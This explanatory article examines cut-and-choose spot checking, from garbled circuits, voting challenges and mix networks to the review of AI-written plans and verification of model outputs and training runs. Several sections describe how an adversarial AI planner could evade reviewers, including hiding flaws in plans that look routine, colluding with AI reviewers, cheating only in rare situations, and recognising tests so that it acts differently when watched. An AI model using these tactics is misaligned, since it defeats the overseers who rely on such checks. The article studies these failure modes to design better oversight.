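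These systems have therefore provided little evidence so far about how random opening holds up against thieves. Their security arguments are also uneven. Alpen Labs promises a complete security analysis in *Introducing Mosaic* (2026), whereas the Mosaic paper, according to its abstract, sketches why the protocol is secure. BABE's main theorem assumes that both parties were honest during set-up, and a separate counting argument covers the cut-and-choose. In *TRAPGC-DV*, Futoransky, Barbàra and colleagues (2026) point out that several earlier designs, including BitVM3 and Glock, lack a formal analysis of how they behave as part of a larger system. They prove such a result for their own protocol, which also uses cut-and-choose.

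During preparations for launch, participants in Aave's forum asked two questions that the proofs don't cover, namely who controls parts of the vault infrastructure and what happens in an emergency pause. A lender who can't sell the collateral while prices are falling may lose money even if every garbled circuit is correct.

The proofs inside the circuits are another possible weak point. Abrams (2026) reports in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* that on 6 December 2026 the foundation warned that a cryptographic system behind privacy applications such as Tornado Cash is vulnerable to today's computers. Tornado Cash and BABE both use Groth16 proofs on an elliptic curve called BN254. If the weakness lies in that combination, an attacker could forge a proof that a correctly garbled circuit accepts, however many copies the other party has opened.

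### Challenging a voting machine

Some electronic voting systems publish all the encrypted ballots so that anyone can check the count. But voters can't read an encrypted ballot, so a dishonest device could encrypt a vote for a different candidate without their noticing. In 2006 the cryptographer Josh Benaloh proposed a form of cut-and-choose that voters can do themselves.

1. The voter makes a choice. The device encrypts it and commits to the result, for example by printing a hash.
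2. Only then does the voter decide whether to cast the ballot or challenge it.
3. If the voter challenges it, the device reveals the randomness it used. Anyone can then repeat the encryption and see which candidate the ballot contains. The ballot is no longer secret, so the voter discards it and starts again.
4. If the voter casts the ballot, it stays closed.

Helios, a web-based voting system that Ben Adida introduced in 2008, works this way. The International Association for Cryptologic Research has used it to elect its board.

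Challenging ballots protects an election as a whole but gives a single voter little protection, since a voter who never challenges a ballot never catches anything. If devices alter m ballots and voters challenge each ballot independently with probability p, the fraud goes undetected with probability (1 − p)^m. With p = 1%, altering 100 ballots goes undetected 37% of the time, and altering 500 less than 1% of the time.

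This calculation assumes that everyone who challenges an altered ballot notices the change and reports it. If only one challenger in ten does, the effective rate falls to 0.1%, and the chance of altering 500 ballots undetected rises to 61%.

Experiments with voters suggest that such low rates are realistic. Acemyan, Kortum and colleagues (2014) asked volunteers to vote with Helios and two other verifiable systems. Across all three, the volunteers cast only 58% of their ballots, and even fewer completed the verification. Some believed they had voted when they had not.

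Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues (2020) tested whether people notice manipulation by setting up a realistic polling place with 241 participants and machines that changed one vote on every printed ballot. Without special prompting, 40% of the participants looked over their ballots, and 6.6% told a poll worker that something was wrong. Checking these ballots was easier than carrying out a cryptographic challenge, since participants only had to read plain English. But people may take more care in an election that matters to them.

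Internet voters in Estonia have been able to check their ballots with a phone since 2013, and roughly one in twenty does so. They check the ballot they cast, so this isn't a Benaloh challenge, but the figure gives some idea of how many people will take an optional extra step.

The formula also requires that the device can't predict who will challenge. If most voters who challenge do so on their first ballot and then cast the second, a device can encrypt first ballots honestly and alter second ones. Culnane and Teague (2016) modelled this as a game between voter and device and concluded that election officials have no natural strategy to recommend, but Jamroga (2023) argues that simple, rational strategies exist. Voters have no joint coin toss to rely on, and people are poor at choosing randomly. A device may also be able to guess from a voter's hesitation or use of large print that a challenge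 is unlikely.

Finally, a voter who catches a cheating device may be unable to prove it. If the opened ballot shows a vote for B and the voter claims to have chosen A, officials can't tell whether the device cheated or the voter made a mistake or lied. An evaluator who opens a false garbled circuit doesn't have this problem, because both parties agreed on the correct circuit beforehand. Election officials would need to decide in advance how many complaints should trigger an investigation.

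### Opening half the links in a mix network

After voters cast their ballots, a mix network separates the votes from the voters' names. Each server in the network takes a list of encrypted votes, re-encrypts them so they look different, and outputs them in a new order. A dishonest server could replace some of the votes.

Jakobsson, Juels and Rivest (2002) proposed randomized partial checking to catch such a server. The server shuffles the list twice and commits to the links between the input list, a middle list and the output list. A public coin toss for each vote in the middle list then decides whether the server must reveal where that vote came from or where it went. The server never reveals both, so nobody can follow a vote from the input list to the output list. A server that replaces one vote should be caught half the time, and one that replaces k votes should go undetected with probability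 2^-k.

Khazaei and Wikström (2013) showed in *Randomized Partial Checking Revisited* that the original description of randomized partial checking was flawed, and that practical attacks could break the correctness of the count and the privacy of the votes. They found that the attacks applied to implementations in two voting systems, Civitas and Scantegrity.

One gap is that a server can drop Bob's vote, put two re-encrypted copies of Alice's vote in the middle list, and commit to Alice's vote as the origin of both. Each link is true, so an auditor who only checks links one at a time will never notice. An auditor who compares them sees the duplicate only if the coin tosses reveal the origin of both copies, which happens a quarter of the time. The server can therefore replace k votes undetected with probability (3/4)^k. For 20 votes this is about 1 in 315, whereas the original bound was 1 in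 a million.

Küsters, Truderung and Vogt (2014) later formally analyzed mix networks in which each server removes a layer of encryption. They found that these networks provide reasonable privacy and verifiability with the repairs Khazaei and Wikström had proposed. For networks that re-encrypt votes, as in the example above, Khazaei and Wikström advised against using randomized partial checking at all.

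## Which parts of the guarantee carry over to plans written by an AI

Ballots differ from garbled circuits in ways that make random opening less effective, and plans written by an AI system differ even more. The method still seems to suit such plans, because some proposals for safe AI already have one system write many candidate plans and others inspect them before anyone acts.

### The open agency model

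Eric Drexler described such a proposal in 2023, in *Notes on AI for complex, consequential problems*, as an alternative to a single powerful agent that has its own goals, plans in private and carries out its plans itself. In what Drexler calls an open agency, generative models are given a goal and write a variety of plans, most of which are never used. Other AI systems criticise and compare the plans to help people choose. Separate agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with budgets and schedules, and other systems monitor the results so that people can revise the plan. This approach suits long projects such as building a factory or developing a drug. For fast, narrow tasks such as driving, Drexler considers a single agent efficient and unproblematic.

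Drexler has kept to this division of work since. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, an essay from January 2025, leaves the choice among plans to humans, advised by AI systems that compete to find problems. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later retrospective on Drexler's essays, argues that the structure can produce trustworthy results even from unreliable components. Cut-and-choose does this for garbled circuits by letting the evaluator get a correct answer from a garbler it doesn't trust.

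None of these texts mentions cut-and-choose. The comparison below is new, as are any calculations not attributed to a named source. The planner is the AI system that writes the plans, and the reviewer is the person or system that inspects them.

### Choosing a plan on its merits

Copies of a garbled circuit all compute the same function, so the evaluator loses nothing by choosing at random which ones to run. But plans for a factory differ in site, cost and risk, and people ask for many plans so they can pick the best.

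Suppose the planner writes 100 plans and the reviewer reads 20 of them at random, recognising every flaw. If the reviewer finds none, it carries out one of the other 80, also at random. With b bad plans, the planner succeeds with probability

C(100 − b, 20) / C(100, 20) × b/80.

If the plan to be used is chosen at random, a malicious planner does best by submitting four bad plans, and even then it succeeds only 2% of the time. But nobody would choose a factory plan at random. If the reviewer picks the most attractive unread plan, the planner can put its only flaw in the plan it expects the reviewer to pick. The flaw then gets through 80% of the time, because the random sample includes that plan only one time in five. Cut-and-choose fails if the maker can predict which copies will be used, and choosing on merit lets the planner predict this.

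Choosing also gives people little control over the details of a plan. A reader commenting on *Notes on AI for complex, consequential problems* pointed out that even picking one of four billion proposals conveys only 32 bits about what people want, while a serious proposal contains thousands of bytes. Picking one of 100 conveys fewer than seven bits. The planner determines the rest, including any small detail that could hide a flaw. The commenter suggested that people instead compare successive pairs of plans, with each comparison conveying another bit.

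### Reading the plan that will be used

An evaluator can't use a garbled circuit after opening it, so it has to judge the copies it runs by the ones it opens. Reading a plan doesn't make it unusable, so the reviewer can inspect the plan it is about to carry out.

Reading the plan that will be used is far more effective than reading a random sample. Suppose a reviewer who reads a flawed plan notices the flaw half the time, and only the plan that will be used is flawed. Reading that plan catches the flaw with probability 1/2. Reading 20 of the 100 plans at random takes 20 times the work and catches it with probability 1/10.

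The only reason to review a sample of the plans, rather than all of them, is therefore to save effort. The saving matters when an AI system writes thousands of plans for different tasks and agents carry out all of them, as with routine purchases or small software changes. The rest of the comparison mostly concerns this case.

### A reviewer who misses flaws

An evaluator who receives a circuit's seed can rebuild the circuit and see for certain whether it is correct. AI-written plans can have seeds too, since generative models produce their output from a prompt and random numbers. Rerunning the same model with the same prompt and seed could reproduce a plan exactly and so prove where it came from. But this wouldn't show whether the plan is good, because the parties have no agreed correct plan to compare it with.

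The evaluator can also check everything in an opened circuit, whereas a plan may not reveal the purpose of the actions it lists. Drexler wants proposals to be interpretable but accepts that people may not understand the messages models exchange while developing them. Another commenter on the 2023 proposal objected that a written plan isn't enough and that developers should also examine the model's internal activity for signs of deception.

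Let q be the probability that the reviewer recognises a bad plan when reading it. If b of n plans are bad and the reviewer reads k at random, the probability that it recognises none of the bad ones is

the sum of [C(b, j) · C(n − b, k − j) / C(n, k)] × (1 − q)^j, taken over j from 0 to b.

The expression in square brackets is the probability that exactly j bad plans are in the sample, and (1 − q)^j is the probability that the reviewer misses all of them. For a single bad plan, the sum simplifies to 1 − qk/n.

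Nuclear inspectors use a formula of the same form. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) explains how the International Atomic Energy Agency calculates its chance of noticing that a country has removed nuclear material. The inspectors measure a random sample of items, and each instrument has some probability of identifying an item with material missing.

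The table applies the formula to 100 plans, of which the reviewer reads 20.

| Bad plans | All escape if q = 1 | All escape if q = 0.5 | All escape if q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 5 | 32% | 59% | 90% |
| 10 | 10% | 34% | 82% |
| 20 | 0.7% | 11% | 67% |

Like the bounds for imperfect checks of garbled circuits, these figures assume that the reviewer misses each flaw independently.

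### Why the exponential bound disappears

The bounds for garbled circuits fall exponentially because good copies make up for bad ones, so the garbler has to falsify many. But if 100 plans are for 100 different tasks, a good plan for one task doesn't repair a bad plan for another. When a single bad plan can do the harm, a reviewer who reads k of n plans, chosen at random, misses it with probability 1 − k/n, even if they recognise every flaw they see. This probability falls only linearly with k, so reading 99 of the 100 plans still leaves a 1% chance of missing the bad one, and getting down to 2^-40 requires reading them all.

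If a reviewer catches a flaw with probability q, a bad plan escapes with probability 1 − q even when the reviewer reads every plan. Using several reviewers helps if they miss flaws independently, because all m of them miss a given flaw with probability (1 − q)^m. At q = 0.5, ten reviewers would miss about one flaw in 1,000, and 40 would miss a flaw with probability 2^-40. But AI reviewers with similar training may have the same blind spots. If 5% of flaws are ones that no reviewer can recognise, the chance that a flaw escapes is at least 5%, however many reviewers read the plan.

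Even very capable reviewers may be unable to find some flaws. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) examines a training method in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a human judges the debate. A known problem is the obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither system can find with a feasible amount of computation. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues hope that a new form of debate will make such arguments a losing strategy, but they list this as an open question.

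An AI reviewer might also deliberately keep quiet about a flaw to cooperate with the planner. In cut-and-choose, the evaluator has a strong incentive to report a bad copy because it would be the one cheated. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler argues that developers can prevent collusion by using many systems with different training and opposing objectives, limiting communication between them, and giving them single decisions instead of a long series. Collusion is then fragile because any one reviewer can expose it.

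Relying on one honest critic to expose a bad plan resembles the cut-and-choose rule that one good evaluation copy is enough. That rule relies on conflicting output labels as proof of cheating. One honest critic is enough only if its objection comes with similar proof, such as a calculation that people can repeat. If people can't tell a justified objection from a false alarm, they have to weigh the critics against each other, and a dishonest majority can win.

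### What a clean sample shows

Sampling is still useful for estimating how often a planner produces bad plans. Suppose a fraction f of its plans are bad and the reviewer recognises every flaw. The probability that k random plans are all good is about (1 − f)^k, which falls to 5% when f is about 3/k. If the reviewer finds no flaws in k plans, it can be 95% confident that at most about 3/k of the plans are bad.

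A reviewer who reads 20 plans and finds no flaws can put an upper limit of about 15% on the share of bad plans. Reading 300 lowers the limit to 1%, but showing that fewer than one plan in a million is bad would take three million plans without a flaw. If the reviewer recognises only a fraction q of the flaws, the limit after k plans rises to 3/(qk). At q = 0.5, finding no flaws in 20 plans is consistent with a bad share of up to 30%. The reviewer also has to know q, which is hard to measure for flaws that nobody has found.

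This kind of estimate suits a planner that makes mistakes but doesn't choose where to make them. If 2% of its sampled plans are bad, about 2% of the others probably are too. People can multiply this rate by the harm a mistake usually does to decide whether the planner is worth using.

When mistakes are rare, testers can sometimes learn more from each test than whether the system passed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that developers typically test language models on hundreds or thousands of requests, while models in use process billions a day. They measured the probability that each request would produce a harmful answer, rather than recording one answer per request. This probability can be above zero even if no harmful answer has appeared. They then fitted a curve to the ten riskiest requests and used it to predict how risky the worst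 request in a much larger set would be.

Forecasts about misuse used 900 requests to predict the greatest risk among 90,000, and 86% of them were within a factor of ten of the true value. That accuracy is useful for planning but far weaker than a cryptographic bound. The method also assumes that requests in testing and in use come from the same distribution. A system could deliberately violate this assumption by behaving differently in use.

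### A planner that chooses where to fail

An adversarial planner doesn't need a high error rate to cause large losses. Suppose it writes 1,000 plans, and a failure would cost $1,000 in 999 of them and $10 million in the other. A reviewer who reads 100 plans at random has only a 10% chance of reading the $10 million plan. If the reviewer finds no bad plans, probably no more than about 3% of the 1,000 are bad, but the $10 million plan could be one of them. Its failure would cost about ten times as much as failures in all the others combined.

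The reviewer should therefore always read the plans that could do the most damage and sample only the rest. This works only if the reviewer can tell which plans are dangerous. A planner that understands the consequences better than the reviewer does could hide its flaw in a plan that looks routine.

The planner could also cheat only in a rare situation. If the situation arises in one task out of 100,000, a sample of 1,000 tasks has only about a 1% chance of including it. The limit of 3/k applies only to the plans from which the reviewer drew the sample, so it may not hold for later plans if the planner changes its behaviour, for instance because it can tell when someone is testing it.

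Finally, the planner can choose flaws that the reviewer is bad at recognising. The relevant q is then the lowest among all the flaws that would do enough harm, not the average for ordinary mistakes. IAEA inspectors plan for the same problem by assuming that a country will spread its theft over whatever number of items gives the lowest chance of detection, as Bevill and colleagues explain.

Joyce, Annadevula and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Model Simulation for Evaluation Of Spent Fuel Pond Inventory Verification Sampling*, give the example of a storage pool that holds 2,500 fuel assemblies with 96 pins each. A thief needs 384 pins to obtain eight kilograms of plutonium. The inspectors measure 25 assemblies with an instrument that can detect a single missing pin, 65 with one that detects a theft only if about 30% of the pins are gone, and ten with one that detects only a completely empty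 assembly.

The thief does best by taking 28 pins from each of 14 assemblies, just below the threshold of the second instrument. The inspectors then detect the theft only 13% of the time. By the same formula, taking 29 pins from each would raise their chance to about 40%, and taking one pin from each of 384 assemblies would raise it to about 98%. A planner that knows its reviewer's weaknesses could similarly choose flaws that the reviewer is likely to miss. Inspectors can measure their instruments' thresholds in advance, but nobody has a complete list of the flaws that an AI reviewer overlooks.

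### Where spot checks work best

Spot checks are most useful when a planner handles many similar tasks and no single mistake matters much. *Low stakes alignment* (Paul Christiano, 2021) defines a situation as low-stakes if people care only about a system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. The system must also be unable to quickly seize resources or corrupt its own training.

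In such a situation, people can correct the system after its first mistakes. Suppose the reviewer reads a random fifth of all plans and recognises half the flaws. The reviewer then catches each bad plan with probability 1/10, so on average nine bad plans get through before the first is caught. If the losses are small and developers can then fix the system, nine failures may be acceptable.

Christiano gives a mathematical version of this argument. Let ρ be the largest loss one decision can cause, L the number of decisions the system makes before retraining takes effect, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss beyond that of a well-behaved system within a constant multiple of ρL√T. With 100 times as many decisions, this limit grows only tenfold, so the limit on the average loss per decision falls to a tenth. The proof covers only a mathematically simple class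 of training problems and assumes that people can score each decision correctly. Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks, but argues for this informally.

Christiano warns that even if safeguards prevent any sudden change, conditions could get worse through thousands of small steps that people don't understand. Checking a random sample of them would not help if every step looked harmless on its own.

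Buhl and colleagues use the low-stakes idea in outlining how a company might argue that an AI research agent is safe to use. The agent works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in a data centre with no outside connection. It returns a research paper, and then the operators reset the data centre. Debate training keeps the share of bad actions below some limit, and the agent needs a certain number of bad actions to sabotage the research.

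For example, suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions, of which at most 1% are bad, and sabotage takes 30 bad actions. The agent can't succeed with at most ten bad actions, however well it coordinates them. The need for many bad actions provides the redundancy that a single harmful plan lacks. But the argument fails if the agent can do the damage in ten actions or coordinate across separate runs. Buhl and colleagues say their argument is not strong with current techniques, and that the low-stakes assumption probably won't hold for the most dangerous systems.

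Combining many answers into one also restores redundancy. Suppose an AI system makes 100 estimates of the cost of a building, each from different data, and the client uses the median. To push the median above all the honest estimates, the system has to falsify at least 50. If the client checks 20 estimates at random and recognises half of the false ones, the system escapes detection only about once in 400 attempts. The same inspection would miss a single bad plan among 100 about 90% of the time. But this method works only for answers that people can average or put to a vote, and few plans are like that.

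An AI planner can easily follow the rule that the maker must commit before the draw, by handing over its complete plans or publishing hashes of them before the reviewer picks a random sample. This is harder when agents revise their plans as they work, as Drexler recommends. The reviewer then has to treat each revision as a new plan, because otherwise the planner could submit a good plan and change it after the inspection.

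### Checking every step or requiring a proof

Authenticated garbling replaced random opening with a check on every gate of a single circuit. The counterpart for an AI system would be to check every step of the one plan people intend to use. Buhl and colleagues propose something similar, with a debate about whether each of the agent's actions is the right next one.

The comparison is weaker than it sounds because a step in a plan has no tag that exposes a false value, so a bad step still goes undetected with probability 1 − q, not 2^-40. Checking each step separately can also miss errors that are harmful only in combination. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that catching such errors may require other methods.

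False alarms are another difference. An honest garbler's tags always pass, but a human or AI reviewer may object to a good step. A reviewer that objects to 1% of good steps will interrupt about 63% of flawless 100-step plans, and people may then start to ignore the objections.

An evaluator that finds a bad tag can abandon the circuit without having changed anything outside the computation, but an agent that stops halfway through a plan may already have spent money or shut down a machine. The reviewer therefore has to check each irreversible step before the agent takes it and make sure that people can safely abandon the plan at that point.

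A mathematical proof can make checking as reliable as it is for garbled circuits. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler expects that AI systems will increasingly write programs together with proofs that the programs work correctly. A simple program can check such a proof, so no one has to trust the system that wrote it. For the property that the proof covers, q is then practically 1, and sampling is unnecessary. Zero-knowledge proofs can likewise remove the need for sampling with garbled circuits.

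A proof covers only what its specification states. People can specify exactly what a sorting program should produce, but to do the same for a plan to build a factory, they would need a mathematical description of the ground, the suppliers and the neighbours, and a definition of unacceptable harm. The researcher known as Davidad has proposed building such a description under the similar name Open Agency Architecture. According to the summary quoted in *Gaia Network*, advanced AI systems would help build a detailed simulation of the world, and developers would formally verify that an AI avoids catastrophic outcomes within it. If the simulation leaves out something important, every plan can pass verification and still fail in the same way, just as every correct copy of a flawed garbling scheme is insecure.

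## Experiments on spot-checking AI systems

Researchers have begun to measure some of the quantities assumed in these calculations. The experiments most like opening a garbled circuit are those that re-run part of an AI system's computation, because the checker can then compare the result with a definite right answer.

### Re-running a model's answers

A company that pays for access to a language model can't see which model writes the answers. The provider might save money by running a cheaper version, or run faulty software without noticing. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) mention a bug at Anthropic that degraded answers for weeks before anyone detected it.

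Repeating a model's computation rarely gives exactly the same text, even with the same settings. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a model received the same input 1,000 times, with no randomness in its choice of words, and produced 80 different outputs. Chips add numbers in varying order, and the resulting rounding errors sometimes change which word the model picks. Karvonen and colleagues therefore measure how far an answer deviates from what a trusted copy of the model would have written.

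A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible token a score, adds random noise derived from a seed to each score, and picks the token with the highest total.

1. The provider and the verifier agree on the model, its settings and the seed.
2. The provider answers requests as usual, and the verifier later picks some of the answers.
3. The verifier feeds each of these answers, with its prompt, through its own copy of the model in a single pass. This is often three to five times as fast as writing the answer.
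4. At each position, the verifier adds the same noise to its own scores. If its top token is the one the provider sent, the deviation is 0. Otherwise, the deviation is the gap between the two tokens' totals.
5. The verifier averages the deviations over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold set from honest runs on different hardware.

For example, if the verifier's totals are 7.2 for "large" and 7.1 for "big", and the provider sent "big", rounding could explain the gap of 0.1, but it could hardly explain a gap of 4.

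In tests on three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, more than 98% of the tokens from honest providers matched exactly. After 300 tokens, or a few paragraphs of text, the method almost perfectly detected a model whose weights had been compressed to four bits. Subtler changes, such as compressing the model's working memory, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. These results are for a false-alarm rate of at most 1%. When the verifier's hardware differed from the provider's, the method missed two of the smallest changes to the largest model, although other ways of combining the deviations detected them.

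The provider does no extra work, and the verifier makes one pass per answer checked. A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust a sample, but Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), by two employees of a company that plans to sell such checks, combines sampling with zero-knowledge proofs by proving only a sample of the model's layers.

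The paper doesn't prescribe a sampling rate. One long answer is enough to expose a provider that always uses the compressed model, but it may not expose a provider that uses it for 5% of answers. A verifier who checks 60 random answers from the second provider has a 95% chance of including at least one from the compressed model. But if each honest answer has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, 60 honest answers have a 45% chance of raising at least one. Unlike an evaluator, who rejects a garbler at the first bad circuit, the verifier therefore can't reject the provider at the first alarm.

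This check works however capable the model is, because the verifier doesn't need to understand the answer. For the same reason, it can only show that the declared model wrote the answer, so a harmful plan passes if that model produced it.

### Re-running pieces of a training run

A verifier can use the same idea to check how a developer trained a model. In Proof-of-Learning, a scheme from 2021, the developer saves the model's weights at intervals and a verifier repeats some of the training steps between them. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed using such records to enforce rules on large training runs. Chips in data centres would occasionally save snapshots of the weights, and inspectors would check that these came from the training run the developer had declared.

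Researchers have since extended the proposal and found ways to defeat parts of it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) applies random re-running to treaties that cover both the training and the use of AI. It warns that a developer could join segments from different training runs and present them as one run, and to prevent this it favours testing every segment with checks that take little computation. *OVIG* (2026) reduces the work by comparing gradients (the corrections that training makes to the weights) and allows for harmless numerical differences. Other researchers have built false Proof-of-Learning records that pass the check and take less computation to produce than honest training.

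Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, measured how often this type of check succeeds when a scientist submits a trained model for a colleague to verify.

1. The scientist publishes the data, model design and training procedure before training starts.
2. The scientist divides the run into segments of 50 training steps and saves the weights at the start and end of each, with a list of the data used. After each pass through the data, the scientist publishes a hash that commits to all these records.
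3. The verifier draws ten segments, using random numbers that don't exist until after the commitment.
4. The verifier repeats the 50 steps of each drawn segment from the saved starting point and compares the final weights with the committed ones.
5. If any difference exceeds a tolerance, the verifier rejects the run. The verifier sets the tolerance by repeating segments of its own training run.

Ten segments made up between 1.5% and 12% of the training steps. If a scientist invents a share s of the run, the probability that all ten drawn segments are genuine is at most (1 − s)^10. The table compares this bound with the results for three types of small model, using 45 dishonest runs for each type and share.

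| Share of the run invented | Predicted to pass, at most | Measured to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

The rate of 49% appears to violate the bound mostly because of bad luck in the draws. In 21 of the 22 runs behind it, none of the ten segments opened was an invented one. In the other run, the verifier opened a segment in which the scientist had computed the first 35 steps and invented the rest, but failed to recognise it as bad. Repeating the segment gave an error of 0.58, just below that verifier's tolerance of 0.65.

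The check caught every run in which the scientist had tampered with the gradients or used falsified data, because those attacks affected every segment. The complete system, which also includes a statistical test, rejected no honest runs for two of the three model types and 4.4% of them for the third. Re-running ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds, but the verifier also trains a reference model, so the whole procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining the model.

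A scientist who tampers with only one segment, for example to plant a hidden flaw, is caught only if the verifier draws that segment. The chance of this is 1.5% to 12%, and it is low for the same reason that a single bad plan among many is hard to catch. If the verifier reveals its draws after each pass through the data, the scientist can also count them and start cheating after the tenth. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the verifier decide separately for each segment whether to check it, with a fixed probability, much as Lindell's evaluator tosses a coin for each circuit.

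These models had at most 500,000 parameters, and nobody in the experiment tried to build records designed to fool the check. The results therefore confirm the sampling formula but do not show that the method would stop a determined developer of a large model.

### How many flaws reviewers find

A reviewer of plans has no correct version to compare them with, so q, the share of flaws it recognises, has to be measured in experiments with known flaws. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to a range of AI systems. The best system found 71 and the worst found 30. Together they found 93, so the systems missed only some of the same errors. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Litvak didn't count false alarms, which would also add up when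 combining several reviewers.

When AI models check program code, their success depends on whether the flaw is visible in the code itself. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude found all five textbook bugs in every attempt. Bugs that broke an industry convention, such as calculating an insurance premium with a fixed 365-day year, were much harder to find. Detection rates for these ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and on how obscure the convention was. *Broken by Default* (2026) returned 89 programs with mathematically proven security holes to the models that had written them, and the models identified 70 (79%) as vulnerable.

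People who use AI to write code may not look for flaws at all. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) observed 14 coding sessions. Only two participants caught security problems that nobody had pointed out, one of them by asking the AI. The other 12 either didn't review the code for security or were satisfied with it, so the sessions show more about participants' habits than their ability to find flaws.

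Mathematical proofs allow a stricter test because experts can usually agree on whether a proof is valid. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), an ordinary AI reviewer found the errors in 8 of 10 invalid proofs. A version that checked every step separately rejected all 10 but also failed to verify 3 of the 11 valid ones. *SnapJudge* (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rate the severity of problems in proofs. It gave high ratings to 12 of 17 proofs in which human reviewers had found a flaw, and to 2 of 13 that reviewers had described as correct. At that rate of false alarms, a reviewer who reads 20 good plans would object to about 3.

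Instructions for AI agents resemble plans more closely than proofs do. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) collected 1,912 concerns that people had raised about changes to such instructions and experts considered valid. Three AI reviewers, given the same changes, raised between 1.3% and 3.9% of them. The scoring was strict because a reviewer had to make the same point and support it with a quotation, and the concerns ranged well beyond serious flaws. But the AI reviewers also focused less on missing content, which accounted for a quarter of human comments and only about 5% of AI comments in the paper's broader comparison. This fits Litvak's finding about omissions.

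The table puts these rates into the formula for an imperfect reviewer. The third column applies when the reviewer reads the bad plan. The last two columns apply when the reviewer reads 20 plans chosen at random from 100.

| Reviewer and material | Share found (q) | Bad plan escapes if read | One bad plan in 100 escapes | Ten bad plans in 100 all escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewer | 100% | 0% | 80% | 10% |
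| Psychology papers, all AI systems together (Litvak) | 93% | 7% | 81% | 12% |
| Research-level proofs, ordinary AI reviewer | 80% | 20% | 84% | 16% |
| Vulnerable code, reviewed by the model that wrote it | 79% | 21% | 84% | 17% |
| Proofs from withdrawn papers, GPT-5.6 Sol | 71% | 29% | 86% | 21% |
| Psychology papers, worst AI system (Litvak) | 30% | 70% | 94% | 53% |
| Agent instructions, best AI reviewer | 4% | 96% | 99% | 92% |

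When only one plan is bad, a perfect reviewer does little better than GPT-5.6 Sol, because both leave 80 plans unread. Reading more plans helps far more than improving the reviewer's accuracy. The reviewer's ability matters most for the plan people are about to use, where the chance of a miss ranges from 7% to 96%.

Some of these rates are based on very few cases. Finding eight of ten errors is consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 44% and 97%. A rate measured on one type of material may also be a poor guide to the rate on another, as the results for textbook bugs and industry conventions show.

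### Reviewers who check less

A reviewer may also stop looking before it finds a flaw. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a reviewer that needs five minutes on average to find a defect. Repairing a defect takes ten minutes, and missing one wastes ten hours. To minimise the total time, the reviewer spends about 12 minutes on each draft if 10% of drafts are defective, but less than one minute if 1% are. In both cases, 0.85% of the drafts go out with a defect. A more reliable author saves the reviewer time, but this percentage doesn't fall until the author is so reliable that the reviewer stops checking altogether.

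Lijo then tested an AI reviewer on short reports with nine figures each, which it could check against company filings. When told that the author made errors a tenth as often as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per report than when it knew the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of reports, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The experiment used a single model, but it suggests that if a planner behaves well for long enough, its reviewers may be checking its work less by the time it submits a bad plan.

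People can use random sampling to check whether an AI reviewer is still reliable. *Evaluating Frontier LLMs on PhD-Level Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) had people recheck a random 20% of an AI reviewer's verdicts on proofs, and accepted the whole batch if they disagreed with no more than a fifth of that sample. This threshold is good enough for comparing models' average scores, but would be far too lenient for approving plans where one mistake could do great harm.

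### When the planner knows more than the reviewer

All these rates were measured on flaws that somebody already knew about. They are likely too optimistic for a planner more capable than its reviewers, though none of the experiments shows by how much.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) tested 29 AI reviewers on solutions that leading models had written for recent, difficult mathematics problems. One reviewer scored 78.3 at finding errors on an older, easier test, but only 37.3 on this one. In the step-level study, the ordinary reviewer missed two invalid proofs because they presented unfamiliar false mathematical claims in a rigorous and plausible form, which a capable planner could do deliberately.

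In research mathematics, some AI authors already work near the limits of what their reviewers can check. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that a checking system called OSVerify found a significant mistake in each of eleven preprints that OpenAI had released. OpenAI's own review had missed these mistakes, although the main conclusions survived the corrections. In another case, GPT-6 Pro repaired a faulty proof, three further reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong, and OSVerify then found an error that broke the proof. If each reviewer independently caught half of all errors, all three would miss one error in eight, so one such case isn't strong evidence of a shared blind spot. But shared blind spots are most likely when the author and reviewers come from the same company, as they did here.

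A reviewer who reads only an AI agent's plan can judge it correctly and still miss errors the agent makes in carrying it out. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), AI agents carried out 717 everyday tasks using plans with the highest quality rating. They got 235 of the tasks wrong, mostly by entering a wrong value or failing to produce a valid action.

### Models that recognise a test

A garbler can't tell check copies from evaluation copies when it builds them, but an AI system may notice that it is being tested, because developers usually test it on made-up tasks. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell 413 records of tests from 333 records of real use. The models rated a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three closed model families, the newest model did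 best.

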